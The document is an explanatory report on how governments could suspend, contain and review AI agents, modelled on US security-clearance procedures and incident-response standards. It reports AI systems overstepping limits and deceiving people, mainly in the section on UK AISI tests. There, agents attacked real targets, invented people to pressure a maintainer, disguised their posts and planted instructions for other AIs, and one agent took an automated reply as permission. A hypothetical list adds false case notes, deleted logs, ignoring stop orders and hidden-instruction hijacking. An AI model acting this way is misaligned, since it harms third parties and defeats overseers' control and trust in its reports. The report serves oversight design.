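# Suspending, Containing and Reviewing AI Systems in Government After Disqualifying Behaviour

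## What authority a government AI system holds, and what can be taken away

Government agencies use AI systems to answer questions from the public, sort applications, write software and carry out office tasks. These systems need permissions, such as an account, access to records and perhaps the ability to send payments. When a system acts outside its permissions, or uses them in a way nobody intended, officials have to decide whether to withdraw them, how to do it quickly, how to find out what happened and whether to give any of them back. Governments have long had similar procedures for employees who hold a security clearance (a determination that a person is eligible for access to classified information). No government appears to have published a complete equivalent for AI systems. The United States, at least, has some early drafts about AI and general rules for computer systems that agencies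 can stretch to cover much of what is needed.

An agency can only withdraw authority that it gave. If an outside company's AI gets into a government website without authorisation, the agency has suffered an intrusion. It can block the traffic, but it can't suspend the AI's permission because it never gave any.

### Model, system, agent and instance

An order to switch off an AI is clear only if everyone agrees whether it applies to a model, an AI system, an agent or an instance. A model is the trained network, which has a name and a version number. An AI system is a model as an agency uses it, together with its instructions, tools, data access and surrounding software. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools as well as by answering. An instance is one running copy of an agent or model, and there may be thousands of them.

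The difference between a model and an agent shows up in the machinery. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describe a design in which agent software takes in instructions, fetches further information, passes it to a separate reasoning model, processes the results and may then act. The exchange can go round many times before the user gets a response. So the model's output names an action, and the software around it carries the action out. That software is usually the part an agency controls. (Their paper is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, which develops security standards for federal computer systems. Since an executive order of September 29, 2026, US agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for "AI", as in the title of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super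 Intelligence Systems COSIS*; older publications keep their wording.)

Stopping an instance means ending one running process. The other instances keep running, and they probably have the same fault because they share a model and instructions. Many hosting arrangements will also start a replacement automatically. To stop the agent, an administrator has to shut down every instance or take away the tools, though instances without tools can still read and draft. Taking down the AI system ends the agency's whole deployment, but the same model may keep running as part of another system in the same building.

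Withdrawing the model affects all of these at once, along with the systems of every other customer. If the developer (the company or body that trained the model) hosts it, only the developer can withdraw it, and the agency can only stop sending it requests. If the agency runs a copy on its own machines, the agency can delete that copy, but the developer has no access to it. Revoking a clearance is simpler because it applies to one person.

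### The benefits agent, an invented example

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to process claims. The agent reads claims, writes to the case database and issues small payments. The developer hosts the model, and the agency accesses it over a network under a contract. Many instances of the agent run at once, and together they make 20 write actions a minute. A write action is anything that changes a record or sends money.

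At that rate, an hour's delay allows up to 1,200 actions that somebody may later have to check, and a full day's delay allows up to 28,800. Most might be correct, but a person or another program would have to go through them to find out which.

### The layers of authority

Different people grant different layers of the agent's authority. Titles vary between agencies, but in a US federal agency the arrangement would look roughly like this.

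| Layer | What it permits | Who grants it | What is left if only this layer goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Running the system at all | The authorizing official, a senior executive | Working software, live accounts and a contract, but no permission to run |
| Contract | Use of the developer's model and hosting | A contracting officer, on terms agreed with the developer | The agency's own software, with no model behind it |
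| Account and credentials | Logging in to the database and the payment system | Administrators acting for the system owner | Running instances that cannot log in |
| Tools | Particular actions, such as issuing a payment | The system owner and whoever owns the connected system | An agent that updates cases but cannot pay |
| Data permissions | Reading or changing particular records | The owner of the data | An agent that sees fewer records, or reads without writing |
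| Decisions | Settling a claim, or only drafting the answer | The officials in charge of the benefit, within the law | An agent that drafts for a caseworker to sign |

Removing one of these layers does not automatically remove the others. When the senior executive withdraws the authorization to operate, the agent loses its permission to run, but somebody still has to end the processes and disable the account. Disabling the account may stop the work in seconds while leaving the authorization and the contract unchanged.

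NIST's thinking about agents has mostly concerned credentials. Booth and colleagues are considering OAuth, a standard under which a server issues tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission, and a related standard that lets an organisation create, update and revoke identities across many systems at once. They also want to tie each agent to the human user on whose behalf it acts. But these are plans for a project, and they put the hard parts to the public as questions, including how to give an agent only the access it needs ("least privilege") when nobody can fully predict what actions its task will require. An administrator could break the benefits service by granting its agent too little access, and would discover only afterwards that they had granted too much.

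In a later post that draws on replies to the paper, NIST argues that many of the identity problems with AI agents are decades-old problems in identity management, and that work on them should start with existing standards.

Decision-making power is harder to see than the other layers because access settings don't show it. An agent that drafts a refusal for a caseworker to sign has less authority than one that sends the refusal straight to the claimant, even if both use the same account and tools. The difference lies in the agency's rules and in how people work, so if a caseworker signs every draft unread, the agent is effectively making the decisions.

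### The authorization to operate

The top layer, the authorization to operate, is the nearest thing the US government has to a licence for a computer system. NIST's glossary entry *Security Authorization (to Operate)* defines it as a senior federal official's management decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk. That risk includes risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation, and the official accepts it on the basis of an agreed set of security and privacy controls. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the authorizing official is the chief information officer.

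A circular from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to follow the authorization process, and NIST (2021) states that a system cannot run without an authorization. The system owner assembles a package of the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. The authorizing official reads it, consults colleagues and decides whether to authorize the system. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) allows only the authorizing official to accept the risk, and the official cannot delegate the decision. NIST also bars the system owner from being the authorizing official, because of the conflict of interest. Where an outside provider runs some of the controls under contract, the agency must ensure that the provider supplies the information the official needs.

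An authorization has terms and conditions and normally an expiry date. If the agency monitors the system well enough, it can replace the expiry date with reviews at a set frequency. Some events can also prompt an early review. NIST's examples include a new vulnerability, a significant change to the system and a change in the supply chain. When a developer replaces one model version with another, that seems to count as a significant change if it affects security or privacy, though NIST's list predates agents and doesn't include this case.

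NIST says the official can also revoke the authorization if the risk has become unacceptable or if someone has violated a policy, a rule or the terms of the authorization. When the official denies authorization to a running system, all activity stops. The official can authorize the system again once the owner has reduced the deficiencies to an acceptable level.

If those terms cap each payment the benefits agent makes at a fixed sum, one payment above the cap breaches them and gives the official a ground to act. If they cover only encryption and passwords, the official has to argue from general risk, which takes longer and invites dispute. Agencies would do well to write limits on an agent's actions into the terms before it starts work.

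An agency can issue an "authorization to use" for a system that another federal body has already authorized, after its own official has reviewed the provider's package. Many agencies may therefore rely on one hosted model, each under its own official's decision. One agency can withdraw its authorization without affecting the others', and the other agencies may not learn why.

### The ordinary cycle of incident response

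The other established procedure is incident response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) contains NIST's current recommendations, numbered SP 800-61 Revision 3. They do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. The document replaced a 2012 edition, written when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually clear one up in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

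The cycle consists of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and learning. Suppose a thief steals a benefits agency caseworker's password and redirects payments to his own bank account.

Long before the incident, the agency prepared by keeping logs, testing its backups and writing a policy that names which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. Detection begins when monitoring software flags a strange login. Staff compare the evidence with criteria they set in advance and declare an incident. In the response, they estimate how serious it is, work out the sequence of events and the root cause, and notify everyone they are required to. They also contain the incident by stopping it from spreading, perhaps by isolating a machine. Then they disable the stolen account and close the security hole the thief used. To recover, they restore the damaged records from a clean backup and confirm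 that everything works normally.

Nelson and colleagues want agencies to share lessons as soon as they find them, while the response to an incident is still going on, instead of waiting for a meeting at the end, as was once the practice. They also say that contracts with outside providers should define who is responsible for what, including whether a provider may deactivate a service at once to contain an incident. This advice is also useful for contracts with AI developers.

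### When the system itself is the source

When an intruder uses a stolen password, the computer system is the target, and the remedy is to restore it to its previous state. But an agency's own AI agent can also pay the wrong people through its own valid account.

An agent's misconduct does not obviously count as an incident. The legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", but an agent with a valid account arguably has some authority. The definition also covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, which could include an agent's misconduct if the agency has written a policy that applies to agents. All seven of their examples involve an attacker.

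Detection still works fairly well when the AI system itself is the problem. The monitoring advice includes deviations from expected activity, whoever or whatever causes them, and cloud services that behave unexpectedly. The later steps are harder because there is no malware to delete or stolen password to change. A clean backup can repair the case database, but reinstalling the same model with the same instructions restores the system that misbehaved. For a human insider, the advice is to notify human resources, which can open a disciplinary case. There is no equivalent department for an agent, and the response cycle has no stage for deciding whether the restored system should get its old permissions back.

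The authorizing official would decide that question by weighing whether the controls around a system keep the risk acceptable. The terms and conditions bind the system owner. The procedure has no set step for considering a finding about what the agent did and whether it would do it again, although the official could take one into account. Halting all activity also stops every tool the agent uses, when the fault may lie in only one.

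NIST is working on parts of this. It plans a series of control overlays, which are sets of security controls adapted to particular uses of AI. In January 2026, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) put the volume on agents last of five, with the whole series due to be final in 2027. A project on agent identity at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is at an earlier stage. As of November 2026, the centre had published a summary of the comments it received and was still asking for more, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Both projects concern how to secure agents and control their access, but neither sets out how to judge an agent after it has misused its access.

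### The order of the steps

A procedure for the benefits agent would have to combine these pieces. It starts with a trigger, a stated event or level of evidence that obliges someone to act. An authorised person then orders a suspension, which temporarily removes some or all of the agent's authority while the facts are still being established, and is not a finding against it. Technicians carry out the order through containment, which stops the agent from acting further or its effects from spreading. Staff then preserve the records and tell the people whose claims the agent may have mishandled. A formal review weighs the evidence and ends either in restoration, the return of some or all authority, usually in stages and under conditions, or in revocation, the final removal of authority.

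In practice the steps overlap. Ending an instance can erase the record of what it was doing, so the technicians need to know what to save before they stop anything. While they work that out, the agent continues to make 20 write actions a minute.

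## How governments suspend and revoke the clearances of people

In the United States, most of the procedure for taking away a person's clearance comes from the White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995). A section of the U.S. Code had already required the President to set procedures for access to classified information. According to the text that ProPublica reproduces, those procedures must ensure that employees learn why they are losing access and can respond to the evidence before the decision becomes final.

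A clearance allows a person to see information up to a certain level, but it doesn't by itself give access to any particular file. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", which means that whoever holds the information has determined that the person requires it for official work. An agency can therefore cut off access while leaving the clearance in place, by deciding that the person no longer needs access. Under the order, that decision is conclusive. If the need returns, the agency can usually restore access without a new investigation, provided the last one is less than five years old, the person has the same employer and nothing adverse has come up. This is a sensible way to handle someone who changes jobs, but an agency with doubts about an employee could misuse it to avoid the formal process.

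The order separates decisions about hiring and firing from decisions about eligibility, though people whose work requires a clearance often lose their jobs when they lose the clearance.

### From a report to a suspension

Suppose that an analyst at a defence agency owns part of a foreign company and has never reported it. A colleague might tell the security office, since the order encourages cleared employees to pass on anything that raises doubts about someone else's eligibility. They must also report security violations and any contact with people who seek unauthorised access. More detailed reporting rules are in SEAD 3, one of the directives on the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page. (SEAD stands for Security Executive Agent Directive. The Director of National Intelligence issues these directives, and they apply across the executive branch.)

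Investigators might also find the company themselves. Agencies reinvestigate cleared staff periodically, and can do so at any time if they have reason to believe that someone no longer meets the standards. To get access, employees must consent to checks of their bank, credit and foreign travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards. An agency can use that consent on certain grounds, such as heavy debt or unexplained wealth. Continuous vetting now supplements these checks with software that automatically searches criminal, financial and other records and alerts officials to anything new. Agencies with classified networks also run insider-threat programmes, which monitor staff computer use, among other things, for signs of misuse.

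An agency may act on an alert or a report straight away, before establishing whether the analyst has done anything wrong. Its security office can cut off her access locally by taking her badge and closing her accounts, but an adjudicator, an official specially trained in these judgments, decides on her eligibility. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as SEAD 4, list what the adjudicator should consider when a concern arises about a current clearance holder, including whether she reported the matter herself, whether she answered questions truthfully and completely, and whether she has resolved the problem or seems likely to. The last item on the list is whether to suspend her eligibility "pending final adjudication", so suspension comes before any finding.

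The main argument for suspending first is that an agency can restore the analyst's access after a mistaken suspension but can't recover a secret she has passed to someone else. Still, a mistaken suspension keeps her from doing her job while it lasts. Under the order, she has rights to an explanation, a reply and an appeal only once officials determine that she doesn't meet the standards. A suspension isn't such a determination, and the order sets no limit on how long one may last. Under another directive, SEAD 9, people who believe that an agency acted against their clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing can appeal outside the agency once it has ruled against them.

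The Energy Department distinguishes more explicitly between removing someone as a precaution and finding him unreliable. Its Human Reliability Program covers people whose work gives them access to nuclear weapons, certain nuclear materials and related facilities. Under 10 CFR Part 712, a person who comes under suspicion is temporarily removed from those duties while officials decide whether he is reliable. The department keeps the final power to revoke his certification, according to the National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*, a survey of court rulings up to 2026. People at a nuclear site can therefore act quickly, but the contractor that runs it can't make the final decision.

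The programme is separate from the Department of Energy's ordinary clearance rule, 10 CFR Part 710, for which the department adopted the national guidelines that other agencies use.

### How adjudicators weigh the evidence

Those guidelines cover federal employees, members of the armed forces and contractors alike. There are thirteen:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
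- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement and substance misuse
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

Some grounds for suspending or revoking a clearance concern conduct at work, and a few of those could describe an AI system's conduct. Most grounds concern a person's private life, because debt, addiction or a relative abroad might make someone careless or expose them to blackmail.

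Each guideline explains why its subject matters for security, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. The analyst's case falls under the guideline on foreign influence. Its disqualifying conditions include failing to report a foreign association when the rules require it and having a substantial business interest abroad that could expose her to foreign pressure. The adjudicator may find the concern mitigated if her ties make it unlikely that she would ever have to choose between a foreign interest and that of the United States, or if her loyalties at home are so deep and longstanding that the adjudicator can expect her to put them first.

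The guideline also directs adjudicators to consider whether the country is known for targeting US citizens to obtain secrets. If the investments were large enough, a 10% stake in an aunt's bakery in Canada and a 10% stake in a defence supplier in a hostile state would meet the same disqualifying condition, but the mitigating conditions would probably cover only the bakery.

Under the guideline on allegiance, someone who joined a group that planned violence against the government may have a defence if he didn't know its unlawful aims and left when he learned of them. Brief involvement out of curiosity or academic interest can also count in his favour. According to the guideline, there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators.

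The adjudicator has to weigh all this in light of the person's life as a whole, which the guidelines call the "whole-person concept". They consider nine factors. Six concern the conduct: how serious it was, how often and how recently it happened, the circumstances (including whether the person understood what they were doing), the person's age and maturity at the time, their motive, and whether they acted voluntarily. The other three are whether the person has changed, whether someone could put pressure on them, and how likely the conduct is to continue or recur.

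A bad act can still outweigh a good record. Conduct under one guideline can be enough to disqualify someone, even if it was neither recent nor part of a pattern. Several lesser matters can together disqualify someone if they show recent or repeated bad judgment. An agency that finds reliable and significant disqualifying evidence early can stop investigating before it has a full picture of the person's life.

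Candour matters a lot because much of the process depends on what people disclose about themselves. Deliberately falsifying information or refusing to cooperate is a serious concern in itself, so lying to investigators about the company could harm the analyst more than owning the company would.

If the adjudicator remains unsure, they must decide against the analyst, because both the order and the guidelines require adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Adjudicators may find someone eligible only if access is "clearly consistent" with national security. A criminal court, by contrast, acquits when it has a reasonable doubt. The standards differ because a clearance decision is a prediction about risk. An adjudicator can turn someone down without finding that they broke any law, and the person may be entirely trustworthy.

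Some outcomes fall between keeping a clearance and losing it. For less serious matters, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning that similar incidents may lead to revocation. If the conduct would justify revocation but the agency can manage the specific risk, the adjudicator can recommend an exception. For example, the analyst might keep her clearance on condition that she sells her share. Agencies normally record the decision and any exception in shared databases. They generally have to accept each other's eligibility decisions unless they have substantial information that the person may not meet the standards.

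### The statement of reasons, the reply and the appeal

If the adjudicator concludes that the analyst doesn't meet the standards, the agency sends her a statement of reasons, though she may not recognise it as one. ClearanceJobs' *Due process for denying or revoking security clearance* (2020) lists several other names that agencies use for it, including "Letter of Intent" and "Notice of Determination", and explains that the reasons sometimes appear in the letter itself instead of in a separate document.

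From that point the order gives her the following steps. The personal appearance can come at any stage.

| Step | What it involves | Who acts | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Written reasons, as detailed as national security and the law permit | The agency | None |
| Documents | On request, the records behind the decision, as far as freedom of information and privacy law would release them | The agency | 30 days |
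| Reply | A written answer and a request for review, with a lawyer at her own expense if she wants one | The analyst | A "reasonable opportunity" |
| Result | Written notice of the outcome, the reasons, who decided and how to appeal | The agency | None |
| Personal appearance | A chance to present documents and other information in person | An adjudicator or other authority, but not the investigators | None |
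| Appeal | A written appeal, which ends in a written decision | A panel of at least three, two of them from outside the security field | None |

The order sets only one fixed deadline, the thirty days for documents, and doesn't limit how long a whole case may take. Agencies write their own regulations to carry out the order, and these can add deadlines or further hearings.

Some steps protect the analyst from officials who have already made up their minds. She can put her case to someone who did not investigate her, and security specialists are a minority on the smallest permitted panel. But the agency head appoints the panel and can decide the appeal personally after receiving its recommendation.

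The agency head has wider powers than that. If the head or principal deputy certifies that a particular step would damage national security by revealing classified information, the analyst doesn't get that step. The head can also end her access under other legal powers, without any of these steps, after determining that the agency can't follow them consistently with national security. Both decisions are conclusive. The order also isn't intended to create rights that a person could enforce against the government. How well the procedure protects the analyst therefore depends a good deal on whether the agency head allows it to proceed.

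Employees of contractors also have the protection of an older order, President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10865. ClearanceJobs explains that it remains in force alongside the 1995 order, which expressly preserves its procedures. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Executive Order 10865 requires that, before a final revocation, the employee receive a written statement of reasons, an opportunity to respond and to appear before the deciding authority, and an opportunity to cross-examine adverse witnesses. A 1992 Defense Department directive adds a hearing, with the right to a lawyer and to present evidence. The 1995 order doesn't list cross-examination among its steps. If the analyst worked for a contractor, she could question the colleague who reported her, but as a federal employee she may have to answer the report in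 writing.

In the United Kingdom, the department that employs or sponsors a person decides whether to withdraw their vetting clearance. Staff and contractors appeal within the department first, and can then go to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel. The panel is independent of the department but can only recommend an outcome to the department's head. An American panel has more formal power, because its decision is final unless the agency head takes over the appeal, but it sits inside the agency whose decision it is reviewing.

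### What a court will review

An American who loses the internal appeal will struggle to get a court to reconsider the decision. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A civilian worker at a naval facility had lost his job because the Navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had the power to review his removal. A federal appeals court held that the board could also review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

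The Court began from the premise that nobody has a right to a clearance. It reasoned that officials who decide on clearances are trying to predict whether a person might compromise secrets, perhaps under pressure, and that a body without the relevant expertise can't sensibly second-guess that prediction. But the board could still check whether the Navy had refused a clearance, whether the job required one and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures. In its brief at the time, the government accepted that the board could treat a decision as invalid if the agency had not given the employee notice, a statement of reasons or an opportunity to respond.

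Courts have since applied the same distinction between the decision and the process to lawsuits, though the line can be hard to draw. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in 1993 that employees could challenge the constitutionality of questions in the vetting process. In 2012 it let an employee pursue a discrimination claim alleging that a colleague outside the security division had knowingly reported false information about him. Neither case required judges to decide whether an employee was a security risk. But in *Lee v. Garland* (2024) the same court held that it couldn't hear constitutional challenges to the basis of a revocation.

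Courts usually refuse to review a judgment about whether someone can be trusted with secrets, even if the agency doesn't call it a clearance decision. The National Law Review describes the case of Nathan Mowery, whose assignment to the CIA fell through after a psychological evaluation. The CIA maintained that it hadn't formally denied him a clearance, but an appeals court still refused to review the evaluation because it assessed whether he could be trusted with secrets. In 2024 another court applied the same rule to a claim against a private employer, Raytheon. An employee claimed that Raytheon had monitored, reported and fired him for raising concerns about its work, and judging his claim would have meant questioning the Navy's finding that he had broken security rules. One judge dissented, arguing that the rule shouldn't protect a contractor accused of firing a whistleblower.

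Courts can review some decisions about whether a person is fit to work at a nuclear site. Roman Gonzales, a security officer at an Energy Department facility, lost his job after the contractor there revoked his fitness-for-duty certificate. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2026 that it could review the revocation because the certificate concerned whether he was medically and physically able to do the work. The court distinguished the certificate from certification under the Human Reliability Program, which concerns reliability and access to sensitive information.

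### The revocations of 2025

A president has now skipped the procedure altogether, which puts *Egan* to a harder test. On March 22, 2025, President Trump sent agency heads a memorandum directing them to revoke the clearances of named people and rescind their access to classified information. They included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The memorandum also named Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had held a clearance for more than two decades. In 2019 he had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

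The memorandum's stated reason was that access for these people was no longer in the "national interest", and it didn't mention national security. Zaid sued after the agencies revoked his clearance without giving him a statement of reasons or a chance to reply. The government admitted in court that the agencies had carried out no individual assessment.

On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to stop enforcing the revocation of Zaid's clearance. He held that he could hear the case because Zaid was challenging the government's failure to assess whether Zaid was a security risk, not asking the court to make that assessment itself. On the evidence so far, the judge found that the government had revoked the clearance only because Zaid worked for clients who opposed the government, and that doing so probably violated the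 First Amendment.

The judge also thought that Zaid would probably win on due process, even though he had no property right in his clearance. The Constitution protects a person's liberty when the government both changes their legal or professional status and stigmatises them. Zaid had been turning away clients because he could no longer see classified material, and officials had publicly accused the people on the list of abusing public trust. An ordinary revocation would be much harder to challenge on this ground because the agency doesn't announce it.

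Zaid's third successful argument concerned his clients' right to choose their lawyer. The judge also let him go ahead with a claim that the agencies had broken the executive orders and directives on clearances. The government had replied that the President's memorandum superseded those rules, but the President had told agency heads in it to act "consistent with existing law".

The order left agencies free to suspend or revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons through the ordinary process. In January 2026 the government told the judge that it would obey the order while it appealed, but left open a new revocation on new grounds, according to Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*. The following month, the government argued in its appeal brief that courts can't second-guess the executive on who sees sensitive national security material, according to the Washington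 Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on May 14, 2026, together with the government's appeals over executive orders against four law firms. Those orders had also suspended clearances. According to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*, Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, argued that an agency normally looks into a concern first and takes it to the President only if necessary, but that here the President had decided first and left the agencies to carry out his decision.

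*DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer said a president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client. The government's lawyer agreed that courts could not review that either, and named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the only remedies (Law & Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*).

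If the government wins on that argument, the procedures for ordinary cases will remain in place, but a president will be able to bypass them without review by a court in that circuit. The law firms were still waiting for a ruling on November 19, 2026, when *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reported that their lawyer could imagine the administration taking the dispute to the Supreme Court. Zaid's appeal also appeared to be undecided in early December.

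## What behaviour should trigger a suspension, and on what evidence

A security office can suspend an analyst's access on the basis of one credible report and find out later whether the report was true. An agency that runs an AI agent could do the same, but it has to decide beforehand which reports and alarms will trigger a suspension, because an agent taking 20 write actions a minute will leave no time to debate the question once it starts to misbehave. No published government rule appears to list such triggers for an agency's own AI systems. An agency would have to develop its own from the clearance guidelines, the few published tests of how models behave and calculations of costs.

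### Six kinds of misbehaviour

An agent's strange behaviour can have very different causes. For the benefits agent, they might look like this:

- Malfunction: the agent pays a claim twice because the database was slow to confirm the first payment.
- Hijacking by an outsider: a claimant uploads a letter with hidden instructions in it, and the agent follows them.
- Misuse by staff: a caseworker tells the agent to approve a friend's claim.
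- Action beyond the permitted scope: to settle a claim faster, the agent opens medical records that its task doesn't call for.
- False reporting: the agent records that it checked a claimant's income when it didn't.
- Interference with oversight: the agent deletes log entries, or carries on after an order to stop.

A payment to the wrong bank account could result from a malfunction, a hijacking, a dishonest caseworker or an agent that exceeded its scope. Officials usually can't tell which when the payment is first flagged. A trigger should therefore describe an event that anyone can recognise in the logs, such as a payment to an account that doesn't appear on the claim. If officials first had to establish that the agent had "gone rogue", they couldn't suspend it until they had investigated.

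The likely cause still affects how much the agency should suspend. If a caseworker misused the agent, the agency can disable her account and leave the agent running. If a hidden instruction hijacked one instance, every other instance that reads claimants' letters could be hijacked the same way. If the agent exceeded its scope unprompted, the fault may lie in the model, and every other system that uses the model may share it.

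The agency should treat a false entry in a case note as a trigger even if the system didn't intend to deceive, because caseworkers rely on the notes and so will any investigator. A language model can write "income checked" without having checked any income, because that phrase usually comes next in a case note.

### What the UK tests measured

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often AI agents misbehave when working in government. The closest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gives its test agents hacking tasks, each with a defined scope and rules. In July 2026 it reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

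A more serious case became public later that month. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks, in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data. It gave the agents real internet access to download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks in order to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, spread over 10 runs, in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

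In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Agents also tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to pick up, which could have hijacked those systems.

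AISI was testing these agents rather than running a public service with them, but it is a government body, and the agents it set to work went outside the scope it intended. That makes this case closer to the benefits agency's problem than the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal was, because the agent there belonged to OpenAI. The trigger was an ordinary one, as AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines, long before anyone knew why the agents had acted that way.

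Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but that figure is weak evidence of how often a benefits agent would misbehave. The filters were off. The prompt listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that weren't, but as OpenAI points out, it didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although other agents misbehaved with workable instructions. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. Even if the runs had been independent, nine failures in 43 would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

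The software developer Simon Willison thought the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and no filters. Those conditions are a fair reason to distrust the rate, but the behaviour is still a concern because an agency may also give its agents internet access and imperfect instructions.

One possible excuse was that the agent had mistaken real people for characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers then edited the summary of the agent's work so far to say that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall,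 according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

An agent's account of its own reasons is poor evidence, so an agency should base its suspension triggers on what the agent did. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

Similar problems have been found in other developers' models, but the rates can differ a great deal. Anthropic restarted the July run from one point in the transcript and let several models continue. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An agency could therefore change its risk several times over just by replacing one model with another.

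In September, AISI ran a safer test, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Language models generated the entire environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real target. The filters were again off. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, completed a simulated supply-chain attack (one that corrupts software other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then changed the prompt to explicitly restrict the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, Help Net Security also reports.

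Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When an agent asks to do something outside its scope, agencies should therefore make the automatic answer no and send the request to a person as an early warning.

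The main limitation AISI named is that Astra may have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation. In contrast to AISI's findings, OpenAI's own tests in realistic browsing and office settings found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do things like make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

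Both organisations could be right, because they put the models in different situations. The office tests seem closer to a benefits agency's work, but OpenAI was selling the model that did well in them. The agency would do best to test its agent in a copy of its own service and repeat the tests with each new version. AISI had published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* by December, but it measured how well the models could hack, not whether they kept to their scope.

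### The clearance guidelines, rewritten for an agent

Three of the thirteen clearance guidelines describe conduct that an AI system could also engage in. An agency might adapt them along these lines.

| Guideline | What would count against the agent | What could mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Handling protected information | It opens records its task doesn't need, copies them somewhere unapproved, sends them to an outside service or puts one claimant's details in another's letter | Staff gave unclear instructions or set the permissions wrongly; the data never left the agency; the agency has fixed the cause and tested the fix |
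| Use of information technology | It enters a system without permission, uses a password it happened to find, creates accounts, installs software or changes security settings | The agency's own rules allowed the action or plainly seemed to; an outsider hijacked the agent and the agency has closed the route |
| Personal conduct | It makes false entries, hides what it did, behaves differently when it detects monitoring or fails to obey an order to stop | A connected tool gave it wrong data; it corrected the record before anyone asked |

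Mitigating conditions should count more in the final review than in the decision to suspend. An agency that has just found claimants' records on an outside server can first cut off the AI agent's access to data, then check whether someone set the permissions wrongly.

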